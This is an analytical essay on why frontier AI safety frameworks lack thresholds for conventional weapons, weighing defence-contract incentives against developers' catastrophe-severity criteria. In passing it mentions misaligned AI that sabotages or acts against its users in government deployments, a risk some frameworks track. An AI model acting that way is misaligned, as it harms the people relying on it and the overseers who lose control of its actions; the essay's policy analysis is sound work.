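# Whether commercial incentives explain the missing conventional-weapons thresholds in frontier safety frameworks

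## What the frameworks measure and where conventional weapons appear

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the dangerous abilities it looks for in its most advanced models and commits to tests and safeguards that depend on what it finds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its version the Preparedness Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research group that first proposed such policies, dates the earliest one to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published frameworks. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose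 AI asks its signatories for something similar.

Most of these documents cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Most also cover cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. They contain almost nothing on conventional weapons, which here means guns, explosives, missiles, drones and the systems that aim them, but not cyber tools. Several of the companies behind these documents sell to armed forces, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* flagged the industry's turn to military uses as an emerging risk. This raises the suspicion that the sales explain the omission, because a company that sells to a defence ministry has little to gain from a public limit on how far its models may help with weapons.

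To test the suspicion that commercial incentives explain the missing conventional-weapons thresholds, it helps to know exactly what is missing. The gap is less clear-cut than the usual summary of the frameworks suggests.

### From a feared outcome to a safeguard

The core of a framework is a conditional promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an if-then pair: if some indicator of danger reaches a set level, the protections must reach a matching level. The level set for the danger indicator is a capability threshold.

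Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, explains in unusual detail how the company gets from a feared outcome to a threshold. Meta starts with an outcome it wants to prevent, such as a cheap cyberattack that causes mass casualties or heavy financial loss. Its staff and outside experts then write a threat scenario describing how someone could cause that outcome. In this case, an attacker breaks into a network with ordinary defences, moves from machine to machine, and steals or locks whatever is valuable. From the scenario they work out which abilities the attacker would need from a model, for instance mapping a complex network much faster than a professional could, and Meta can test for those abilities.

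The first test is a set of simple hacking puzzles. Meta allows the model ten tries at each, and if the success rate stays below 75% in every category of puzzle, it rates the model "moderate or lower" and stops testing. A model can reach 75% even if it fails most single attempts. If the tries are independent, a model with a 13% chance of solving a puzzle on each try has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten. A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional rating of "high", and Meta holds back the planned deployment until harder tests determine whether that rating is right. In one of these tests, the model must take over a corporate-scale network without setting off its alarms. If the "high" rating is confirmed, Meta may release the model only with safeguards that bring the risk back down to "moderate".

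OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each domain. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and accepted that it therefore needed stronger safeguards.

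A threshold is a working threshold if the developer evaluates its models against it, which is a much stronger commitment than naming a danger. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out four risk levels each for CBRN weapons, cyber operations and advanced autonomy. It also lists loss of control and harmful manipulation as capabilities that Microsoft tracks, but it defines no levels for them and states only that the company is still researching how to evaluate them. A framework can therefore list a domain without having a working threshold for it. This matters for conventional weapons because a few frameworks mention something close to them.

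### Uplift and expected harm

The weapons thresholds mostly measure uplift, which is how much more likely an actor is to succeed with a model than without it.

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

An uplift study, as Meta describes it, directly estimates how much a model helps people do a task. Some participants attempt the task with the model, a control group attempts it with only existing resources, and the researchers compare the results. If 30% of the first group succeed and 10% of the second, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Such studies take time and people, which is one reason developers screen models with automated tests first.

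Measured uplift depends on the baseline. For known biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Meta's control group may use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. These choices can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose that people succeed at some task 10% of the time without AI, 20% of the time with last year's model and 25% of the time with this year's. The new model's uplift is 15 percentage points compared with no AI, but only 5 compared with last year's model. If a developer always measured against the latest available tools, each uplift it recorded could be small even as the total increase over the years became large.

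Uplift is still only a probability. To turn it into harm one needs two more quantities:

expected added harm = number of actors × uplift × harm per success

The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates of the real ones, which nobody knows. If ten groups are attempting a biological attack, a model raises each group's chance of success by 2 percentage points, and a successful attack kills 50,000 people, the model adds 10 × 0.02 × 50,000 = 10,000 expected deaths. If 20,000 people are trying to build a bomb or modify a weapon, the model raises each person's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and each success kills three people, it adds 20,000 × 0.05 × 3 = 3,000 expected deaths. A successful biological attack kills over 16,000 times as many people as a success with a conventional weapon, but the model adds only about three times as many expected deaths. Someone who ranks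 dangers by their worst single event may therefore draw up a different list from someone who ranks them by expected deaths.

The formula also makes two crude assumptions that matter for armies. It assumes that the model leads no new actors to try, and that each actor makes only one attempt. An armed force is one actor, but it may carry out thousands of strikes, and it buys the system for that purpose. Military uplift, meaning uplift in designing, making or using conventional weapons or in planning and targeting with them, therefore covers two different worries, that a small cell will learn to make a better bomb and that a defense ministry will find and hit targets faster. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry is plainly about the first kind of actor, since it concerns help to "novice" users and the harm OpenAI associates with it is terrorism by non-state groups. Anyone writing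 a threshold for conventional weapons would have to decide early on which of the two worries it should address.

### What seven companies cover

The table lists the domains in the frameworks of seven large developers, including two not yet discussed, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the framework of Elon Musk's company xAI (2026). OpenAI has two rows because it published a second document in May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI still calls the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

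| Company | Version and date | Domains | Closest wording to conventional weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | "Weapons development", as one example under automated research |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. For research only: nuclear and radiological, and four kinds of autonomy or evasion | None among the categories |
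| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | None among the categories |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | None among the domains |
| Meta | 2, 7 April 2026 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control. Emerging only: radiological and nuclear; physical autonomy | Drone swarms that injure or kill people |
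| Microsoft | February 2026 | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy; loss of control; harmful manipulation | None among the domains; a general ban on harmful use |
| Amazon | METR's listing of December 2025 | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research | None among the domains |
| xAI | 30 June 2026 | CBRN; offensive cybersecurity; loss of control; harmful manipulation | "Large-scale violence", under the CBRN heading |

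Both parts of the usual summary, that frameworks cover CBRN and cyber and that they leave out conventional weapons, need correcting. First, several companies have no working threshold for radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological threats in its research list, and although its newer document has a CBRN heading, the two upper tiers under that heading describe only biological and chemical threats. Meta classes radiological and nuclear risk as "emerging" on the ground that the hard part is getting the material, which no model can supply. Missing thresholds are therefore not limited to the weapons that these companies' military customers use every day, and any explanation for the absence of conventional weapons has to be consistent with that.

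Cyber is not universal either. METR's comparison lists cyber operations and all four CBRN categories among the concerns of Anthropic's version 2.2. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and none of the four rows in version 3.4's table of thresholds covers cyberattacks. Frameworks can therefore drop categories as well as add them, and this one dropped cyber, at least from the table, while models were becoming much better at hacking.

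Meta's framework comes closest to covering conventional weapons. Its April 2026 revision introduced "physical autonomy", with a sample scenario in which someone uses AI to run swarms of commercial drones that injure or kill people, or destroy infrastructure, far more easily than human operators could. Meta outlines a first test of whether a model can achieve simple goals in a simulated environment, such as flying a drone from down the street to a particular piece of furniture in a house. If the model fails, Meta may conclude that it cannot do so in reality. If it passes, Meta might run a controlled trial in the real world. To reduce the risk, Meta suggests monitoring for queries that look like attempts at weaponization.

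This is the beginning of a conventional-weapons threshold, but Meta writes throughout about what it "may" or "could" do, and says that evaluation methods are too immature for the category to count yet. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, on one of its recent language models, gives results for chemical and biological risk, cybersecurity and loss of control, but not for physical autonomy. The scenario is also narrow, because it requires a model that steers machines with no meaningful human supervision after the first instruction. It would not cover a model that helped engineers design a missile, or helped an officer pick targets while the officer approved each one, however great the uplift.

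The other mentions are less substantial. xAI's safeguards and benchmarks are about weapons of mass destruction, though it says it also wants to prevent the use of its models for "large-scale violence", which could be read to cover a massacre with rifles. Anthropic names weapons development as a field where automated research could upset the balance of power, but it tests only for automated AI research. Another row of its table, on misaligned systems, may one day apply to military customers, since Anthropic expects that the risk of AI sabotage could extend to systems deployed in government. That row covers an AI that acts against its user, not one that gives the user the help they wanted.

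OpenAI's table also mentions armed forces as victims, listing the hacking of military systems among the harms at the Critical cyber level. OpenAI's newer document mentions ballistics as one of the physical obstacles that make a nuclear weapon hard to build. None of the seven companies has a category for explosives, firearms, missiles or targeting. No developer in the table has a working threshold for military uplift, though one has drafted part of a threshold and two others have used wording that hints at one.

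### Rules on use

Any restriction a developer places on help with rifles or targeting must be outside its working thresholds. Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and that "our Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns". A usage policy sets rules for what customers may do with a model, regardless of the model's measured ability. Google DeepMind leaves risks outside its framework to Google's wider safety practices, and Meta leaves harms that do not fit its criteria to "other safety and integrity processes".

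Two of the framework documents themselves contain rules of this kind. Microsoft prohibits the use of its generative AI services "to inflict harm on individuals, organizations or society". Read literally, this forbids much of what armies exist to do, but the sentence comes from a passage on manipulation and doesn't mention weapons or armed forces, so its scope depends on how Microsoft applies it. xAI trains its public models to refuse users who clearly intend to engage in "criminal or dual-use activity". "Dual-use" ordinarily means having both civilian and military (or otherwise harmful) applications, so a model that followed the rule literally would refuse to help with a lot of ordinary engineering. Both clauses are broad enough to include conventional weapons, but neither gives customers or outsiders much idea of which uses it rules out.

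A usage policy binds the customer, whereas a capability threshold binds the developer. If a drone maker asks a model to write software that recognises vehicles from the air, a developer applying a usage policy has to consider who the customer is and what the software is for. It can allow the work for one buyer and forbid it for another without running any test, but it learns of a breach only if it can see what the customer is doing. Under a threshold, the developer would have assessed before release how much better drone makers do with the model than without it, and the result would be the same for every buyer.

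Usage policies and thresholds also fail in different ways. A strict usage policy can still be useless against a customer who lies about their purpose. A threshold catches a dangerous model regardless of anyone's honesty, but it relies on the developer's own tests and choice of baseline, and it doesn't help when a model just below the threshold goes to a customer who plans to do serious harm.

In practice developers combine the two. Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological misuse include filters that block dangerous exchanges and access controls that exempt trusted users from them. Meta plans to make risky cyber capabilities available to "qualified and trusted customers where appropriate". xAI goes further and reserves the option of giving the full functionality of its models only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies. A developer could treat conventional weapons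 the same way by measuring the uplift, filtering the public product and exempting military customers. A threshold would then not have to stop any sales to armies, which counts against the simplest version of the commercial explanation.

Even with an exemption, the developer would still have to measure how much its model helps with weapons, justify the exemption to its own safety staff, and in many cases publish at least some of the results. That is a real drawback for a company with military customers, though a smaller and vaguer one than losing the contract. The commercial explanation is easier to believe if it assumes that companies want to avoid scrutiny than if it assumes they think a threshold would shut them out of the market.

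### Origin and persistence

A full explanation must cover both why the first lists of domains left out conventional weapons and why no one has closed the gap since. Developers have had many opportunities to do so. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026.

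Defence business here means sales, contracts and partnerships with armed forces, intelligence agencies and arms makers, including those a company only hopes to win. It can explain why a company originally left out conventional weapons only if two conditions hold. First, the company must have had such business, or seriously hoped for it, when it drew up its first list. Second, and harder to check, the people who drew up the list must have been likely to include conventional weapons otherwise. If the idea never came up, or was rejected for an unrelated reason, defence business doesn't explain the omission, however early it began.

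Companies draw on shared templates when choosing which risks to cover, which makes it harder to judge whether commercial incentives explain the missing conventional-weapons thresholds. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing domains. xAI follows the European code of practice in its choice of four risk domains, and Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list in an update after the code was completed. A company that copies a template also copies its omissions. The defence business of the firm that wrote the template might therefore explain the gap in every framework based on it, and any defence business at the firms that copied it would be a coincidence.

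A contract signed in 2025 cannot have shaped a list of risk categories from 2023, but it could well be why nobody reopened the list in 2026. For that explanation to hold, there must have been a point when the company could have adopted a working threshold and would have done so if it had no military customers. Inertia is a serious alternative explanation, because a list of predefined categories can stay the same for years without anyone defending it. Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, found that the frameworks tended to stick to such categories and that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

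Commercial incentives might explain why the companies first left out conventional weapons, why they still leave them out, both, or neither, and evidence for one explanation is not automatically evidence for the other. The first depends on whether defence money, or the hope of it, was already a consideration when the companies wrote their first lists, and the second on whether any of them would have added conventional weapons by now without that consideration.

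## The case that defence business explains the gap

Several researchers have argued that commercial interests distort which dangers of AI get attention. Their work supports the idea that defence business explains the missing thresholds, but most of it is about government policy or public debate, not the companies' own frameworks.

### What the critics argue

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that a fixation on hypothetical CBRN weapons has hidden how armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). Their main examples are Gospel and Lavender, systems that the Israeli army used to select targets in Gaza. They acknowledge that neither is a general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, but they see the same kind of work moving to such models. The defence contractor Primer advertises a platform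 that writes targeting reports from publicly available information.

They argue that rules that grew out of CBRN fears do not cover these uses. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but almost no model had reached that figure when they wrote, so the requirement did not affect military uses at the time. They take no position on motive, writing that the omission of ISTAR may be a way to defeat regulation or "merely a lack of consideration". Instead of a capability threshold, they want developers to keep personal data out of commercial models, because such data can help an army find people. They also suggest that armed forces may need separate models.

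Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, come closer to accusing the companies. They start from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy engineers should calculate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risks people already tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody has deliberated about AI in this way, so "those with self-interest in the development and deployment" of the systems set the tolerances by default. They criticise frontier safety frameworks by name, including Google DeepMind's, for failing to justify their safety targets.

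This claim concerns interests and company documents, but adding a conventional-weapons threshold to the frameworks would not address it. Khlaaf and Myers West want the testing that armed forces require of other equipment, which checks a particular system in a particular use against a set failure rate. They worry about a model that picks the wrong target, but a threshold for military uplift would be triggered by a model that picks targets well.

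*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes how an economic interest can change a safety rule without anyone having to argue against safety. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued export rules for advanced chips and models, with limits based on computing power. Within four months it announced that it would rescind them, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomatic relations. That December the government approved sales of powerful Nvidia chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that because officials had never defined the "weaponization" that the rules were meant to prevent, nobody had to show that the danger had passed before lifting them. They add that when evaluation depends on assets that a few firms control, those firms gain power over which risks count as important.

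Gupta and Reddie write about government thresholds for computing power, and their argument carries over to company frameworks only in part. A developer has even more control over its own framework, since it picks the risks, runs the tests and decides what to publish. The phrase "large-scale violence" in xAI's framework is as undefined as the government's "weaponization". But the government had export rules to rescind, whereas none of the large developers has had a working threshold for conventional weapons. The argument therefore helps explain why a vague limit gives way under pressure more than it explains why no large developer wrote a threshold.

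Magazine essays and interviews come closer to making the claim directly. *"AI Ethics" Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use*, in Current Affairs, proposes military funding as "a partial explanation" for the silence on weapons. It argues that researchers with army grants are unlikely to list killing people among the potential harms of their work when that is what the funder wants the work for. However, the essay is about research papers and public debate, and it also gives a different reason for the silence, a belief in Silicon Valley that American power is benign, which could produce the same omission at a company with no military customers.

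Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, goes further in interviews than in her papers. In the AI Now Institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, she describes talk of an arms race with China as a means to "avert safety and security scrutiny within military applications". In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she faults Anthropic's safety policy, from its first version onwards, for focusing on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms. Together these remarks nearly amount to the claim that defence business explains the missing conventional-weapons thresholds, but the present harms in the second interview are things like ordinary chatbot errors, not weapons.

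None of these writers claims that a particular company left conventional weapons out of its framework to protect its sales. That claim is an inference from their arguments, and it has at least four versions, which need different evidence.

### Four ways sales could shape a framework

The most serious charge is that someone at a developer proposed a threshold for conventional weapons and someone else blocked it because of a contract the company had or wanted. There is no public record of such a proposal, decision or motive. Stelling and colleagues found that only three of twelve companies scored above 10% for explaining why they exclude some risks. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk (it must be severe and measurable, for example), but Stelling and colleagues note that neither explains why the excluded risks fail them. Most companies also don't explain other omissions, such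 as harmful manipulation. An outsider therefore couldn't distinguish a company that is hiding a decision about weapons from one that never explains its list.

A company could also end up with the same list without anyone blocking a limit, if its staff simply chose domains where limits would lose few sales. No legitimate customer needs help with a nerve agent, so a limit there is popular and loses almost no business. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a minority of frameworks also cover child sexual exploitation, which has no lawful market. Some limits may sacrifice even less than they appear to. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, Khlaaf dismisses Anthropic's filter for nuclear questions as security theatre, arguing that a model cannot reveal nuclear secrets that were never in its training data.

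The limits that companies do accept on weapons also fit this pattern, although they are rules on use, not thresholds. OpenAI says its Pentagon agreement forbids using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". As *AI companies and the 99 lethal autonomous weapons myth* points out, armies currently gain most from automated systems that support the human decisions behind conventional weapons, and a ban on full autonomy would not affect those systems.

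Nuclear weapons fit this version poorly. Several developers have no working nuclear threshold, although one would cost them almost nothing in sales. Low cost is evidently not enough to get a domain onto the list, so this mechanism can at most explain why costly domains are left off.

Even if a threshold would block no sales, a company that sells help with targeting has reason not to publish a document that classes such help as a hazard. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract paperwork that the news site obtained by suing the government. In these contracts, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The contracts also cleared the companies to receive sensitive information, which could include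 benchmark data for military tasks. A high score on such a benchmark would help a company sell its model to the military, but would count as a warning under a capability threshold.

The law adds to the financial risk of such a warning. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability. They also report that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber, and that the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. This case concerns hacking, and the dates don't prove the motive, but it shows that a developer can quietly remove a threshold after its model exceeds it.

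Some insider testimony also supports avoidance. Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its rules for military use. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she calls the companies' public descriptions of permitted uses "vague by design" and writes that the vagueness preserves "optionality" for their leaders. Her example is a trial of drone swarms in which an OpenAI model turned spoken commands into digital ones. OpenAI said that the trial would have to comply with its usage policy, but whether it did depends on whether that step counts as helping to build a weapon. Shoker relies only on public reporting, and her subject is usage policies, not frameworks. Still, a company can decide later what a vague usage policy means but has much less room to reinterpret a threshold that it must test against, so leaders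 who value optionality have more reason to avoid setting one.

The remaining possibility is that developers are deferring to a customer that doesn't want conventional-weapons thresholds. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* on a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". Such a customer would presumably not welcome a threshold that added safeguards, and therefore refusals, once a model became good at military work.

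The same contracts also contain evidence against the simple version of deference. They commit the companies to "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" so that the Pentagon isn't surprised by what the next models do. The Pentagon evidently wants to hear about some dangers, at least in private. Khlaaf told The Intercept that having companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. That may be right, but it is a different complaint from saying that the Pentagon wants silence. Deference could explain why a company publishes no limit on military uplift, but it doesn't explain well why a company would never have considered the subject.

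### What each version predicts

Each mechanism should leave different evidence. For example, a developer could have suppressed a threshold only if someone had proposed one, while a developer that chose domains because they were cheap to cover may never have discussed weapons.

| Mechanism | Timing | Differences between companies | Internal records | Conduct when a contract is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
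| Deliberate suppression | A proposal or draft category disappears during contract talks or preparations for them | Some companies with no defence hopes adopt a threshold; sellers do not | A draft threshold, and a message citing sales as the reason to drop it | Managers overrule safety staff to win the contract |
| Choosing cheap domains | Costly domains are absent from the first list; others leave it as they become costly | Each company omits what its own customers buy | Talk of the burden on customers, perhaps none of weapons | The company accepts limits on uses nobody yet buys and resists limits on current sales |
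| Avoiding the hazard label | Wording grows vaguer as military sales begin or frameworks become enforceable | Sellers publish less about military ability than non-sellers, even if they test as much | Military test results that staff keep apart from the framework; edits by lawyers | The company negotiates limits privately, or in usage rules, and keeps them out of the framework |
| Deference to the customer | Changes follow the customer's requests or known wishes | Policies vary with what each company's main government customer wants | A request from the customer, or staff guessing at its reaction | The company gives way when the customer objects and may restore the limit if the customer leaves |

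Comparisons between companies can provide the strongest evidence against the commercial explanation, provided that its defenders don't stretch it to fit every case. If a developer with no military customers also lacks a threshold, defenders can always reply that the developer hoped to win some. Almost any company might hope to sell to the Pentagon one day, so that hope is a credible explanation only if there is evidence of it from the time, such as a bid, a lobbying effort or the hiring of a defence sales team.

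Anthropic loosened its scaling policy in February 2026, during its quarrel with the Pentagon, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two were connected. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay critical of the change, the company cited competition when it abandoned a commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. In SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, a television interview, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz attributed the shift to the company's confidence in its product, not to military pressure. Neither account settles whether the quarrel played a part. The episode does show that a developer can weaken a framework and openly cite the market as a reason, so evidence of a commercial motive need not come from secret documents.

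The internal records now public are the wrong kind for testing whether developers suppressed a conventional-weapons threshold. The Intercept obtained paperwork that passed between the companies and the government, and officials had blacked out much of it. A rejected draft threshold would be in a developer's own files. The contracts show what the customer bought and sometimes what it asked for, but the absence of a rejected threshold from them is very weak evidence that none was drafted.

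They are more useful for judging deference, though the facts of the best example are disputed. OpenAI says that the "minimal refusal rates" clause came from an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract omits it. If so, the company turned down its customer's wording on a contract worth up to $200 million, which is evidence against deference. But Biddle also found a document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicating that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded version with the same number as the disputed one. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The clause is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but until someone produces the final text, it is only weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to it.

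A refusal might achieve little. Axios observed in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in. A developer that expects this will see a limit on military uplift as a lost sale with no safety benefit, and may leave the limit out even if its staff think the danger is real.

### Biology and cyber are lucrative too

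One objection to all four versions is that drug companies and security firms also pay for AI, yet most large developers have thresholds for biology and cyber. If money kept dangers out of the frameworks, we would expect these to be missing too.

The usual reply is that safeguards in biology and cyber block few paying customers, whereas a military threshold would flag the very thing that the customer is buying. It helps to write the reply out as a sum:

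sales lost = revenue from the field × share from flagged uses × share of flagged uses blocked

As an invented example, suppose a developer earns $400 million from biology customers. If 1% of this comes from uses its safeguards flag as dangerous, and the safeguards block half of those uses, it loses $400 million × 0.01 × 0.5 = $2 million. Suppose it also earns $100 million from armed forces. If 80% of this comes from uses a military threshold would flag, and the safeguards block 90% of those uses, it loses $100 million × 0.8 × 0.9 = $72 million. On these figures, the reply looks very strong.

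It depends on the last number, however. Developers already exempt trusted users from some of their safeguards, and an armed force with a signed contract is easy to identify. If an exemption cut the blocked share to 2%, the military loss would fall to $1.6 million, less than the loss in biology. The share from flagged uses is also uncertain. The Pentagon contracts cover logistics as well as "warfighting", and a threshold for military uplift need not flag a model that schedules lorries. It would surely flag some of the work, though. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets.

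Cyber is the harder test because the military is buying something close to what the threshold measures. All four contracts list cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems as areas in which the companies and the Pentagon would refine models together. Yet OpenAI has a cyber threshold, publicly placed its Astra model at the Critical level in September 2026, and describes "vital cyber defense efforts" as part of its work for the government. The reply therefore cannot be right as a general rule, since a developer can class an ability as a severe hazard and sell it to the armed forces at the same time.

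A defender of the commercial explanation could answer that cyber is a special case. The skill that finds a hole in a network also helps to fix it, so a warning about a model's hacking ability also advertises the model to anyone with a network to protect. A warning that a model is dangerously good at finding people to bomb has no similar appeal to customers. This answer is plausible, but it changes the explanation. Companies would now be avoiding embarrassment and scrutiny rather than lost contracts. The explanation would then depend mainly on the effect of labelling a capability a hazard, and much less on companies choosing domains where thresholds would lose them little business.

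Neither form of the reply accounts for the rest of the gap. Conventional weapons include pipe bombs as well as guided missiles, and the people who would want a chatbot's help with a pipe bomb are not defence customers. A threshold for helping amateurs with explosives or firearms would cost a company about as little as one for nerve agents, and military customers would not read it as a comment on the armed forces. A company worried that a threshold for bombs would invite questions about missiles could limit the wording to untrained individuals, much as OpenAI's biological threshold refers to novices. Defence business is most convincing as a reason for the silence on targeting and military planning, but it gives developers hardly any reason to leave out homemade bombs.

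## The case that frameworks are reserved for catastrophes

Developers' own explanation of how they choose domains accounts for the missing threshold for homemade bombs much better than defence business does. They say a frontier safety framework adds scrutiny for the few dangers that could kill thousands of people before anyone has time to respond. Most attacks with conventional weapons kill far fewer, so developers leave them to ordinary usage rules. If this explanation is right, a company with no military customers would choose much the same domains.

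### The published criteria

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) sets out in full the case that frameworks are reserved for catastrophes. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published five criteria of its own, and it fully tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets all five.

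| Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Credibility: a credible pathway leads to extreme harm, even if the harm is unlikely | Plausible: one can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to a severe harm |
| Severity and scale: many people could suffer severe harm, or the economy could lose tens of billions of dollars | Severe: thousands of people could die or suffer grave injury, or the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars |
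| Heightened marginal risk: the model adds danger, and is not just a similarly effective substitute for tools such as search engines | Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost, using tools such as those of 2021 |
| Velocity and irreversibility: the impact could be instantaneous or irreversible, typically without adequate warning | Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it from following |
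| No counterpart | Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI could build them, that closely track the potential for harm |

Measurability raises problems that have little to do with how many people a weapon kills. The other four criteria together define what developers mean by a catastrophe.

The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers share no numerical definition of severity. It cites two government definitions for comparison. The UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency requires "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption" but gives no number. OpenAI's threshold is higher, at least for economic damage. An attack that killed 1,200 people and did £30 billion of damage would be catastrophic by the British standard but might not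 meet OpenAI's. The company says it deliberately set a high threshold so that the worst risks get proportionate attention, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

These criteria had some effect on what went into OpenAI's framework, rather than only describing a list that already existed. When the company adopted them in April 2025, it dropped persuasion, reasoning that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies had to come from society as a whole. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns persuasion instead to rules on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Dropping persuasion did not obviously protect arms sales, so the decision makes it more plausible that severity also kept out rifles and pipe bombs.

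But the criteria leave a lot of room for judgement, and companies with similar standards can evidently reach opposite answers about the same danger. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all list harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed a similar risk, but its newer document for regulators lists harmful manipulation too.

Neither set of criteria is good evidence of why the first frameworks left out conventional weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI published those frameworks in late 2023, about a year and a half before either set appeared, and the Frontier Model Forum presents its report as a survey of what developers already do. The criteria are better evidence of why the omission has persisted, since anyone at OpenAI who proposed a conventional-weapons category after April 2025 would have had to show that it met the five criteria.

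### A bomb, a missile and a research programme

The first case is a small group that wants a model's help with an explosive or an armed drone. The pathway to harm is plausible, because people have carried out such attacks many times, but the harm is usually not severe enough. Most bombings kill dozens of people at worst. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people without any chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, so a small group can pass the mark of 1,000 deaths by conventional means. But the hijackers did it by turning airliners into weapons, and a better recipe for explosives would not have given them that opportunity.

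Help with a bomb is also hard to count as net new. Instructions for bombs circulated long before chatbots, and armed groups were already dropping explosives from commercial drones in the 2010s. To qualify, a model would have to change the scale of attacks, their cost or the kind of person who could succeed. Enabling a handful of people to steer hundreds of drones at once would qualify, and Meta's sample scenario for physical autonomy is about that. Explosions are instantaneous, but so are gunshots, so the speed criterion is useful only once the harm is already severe.

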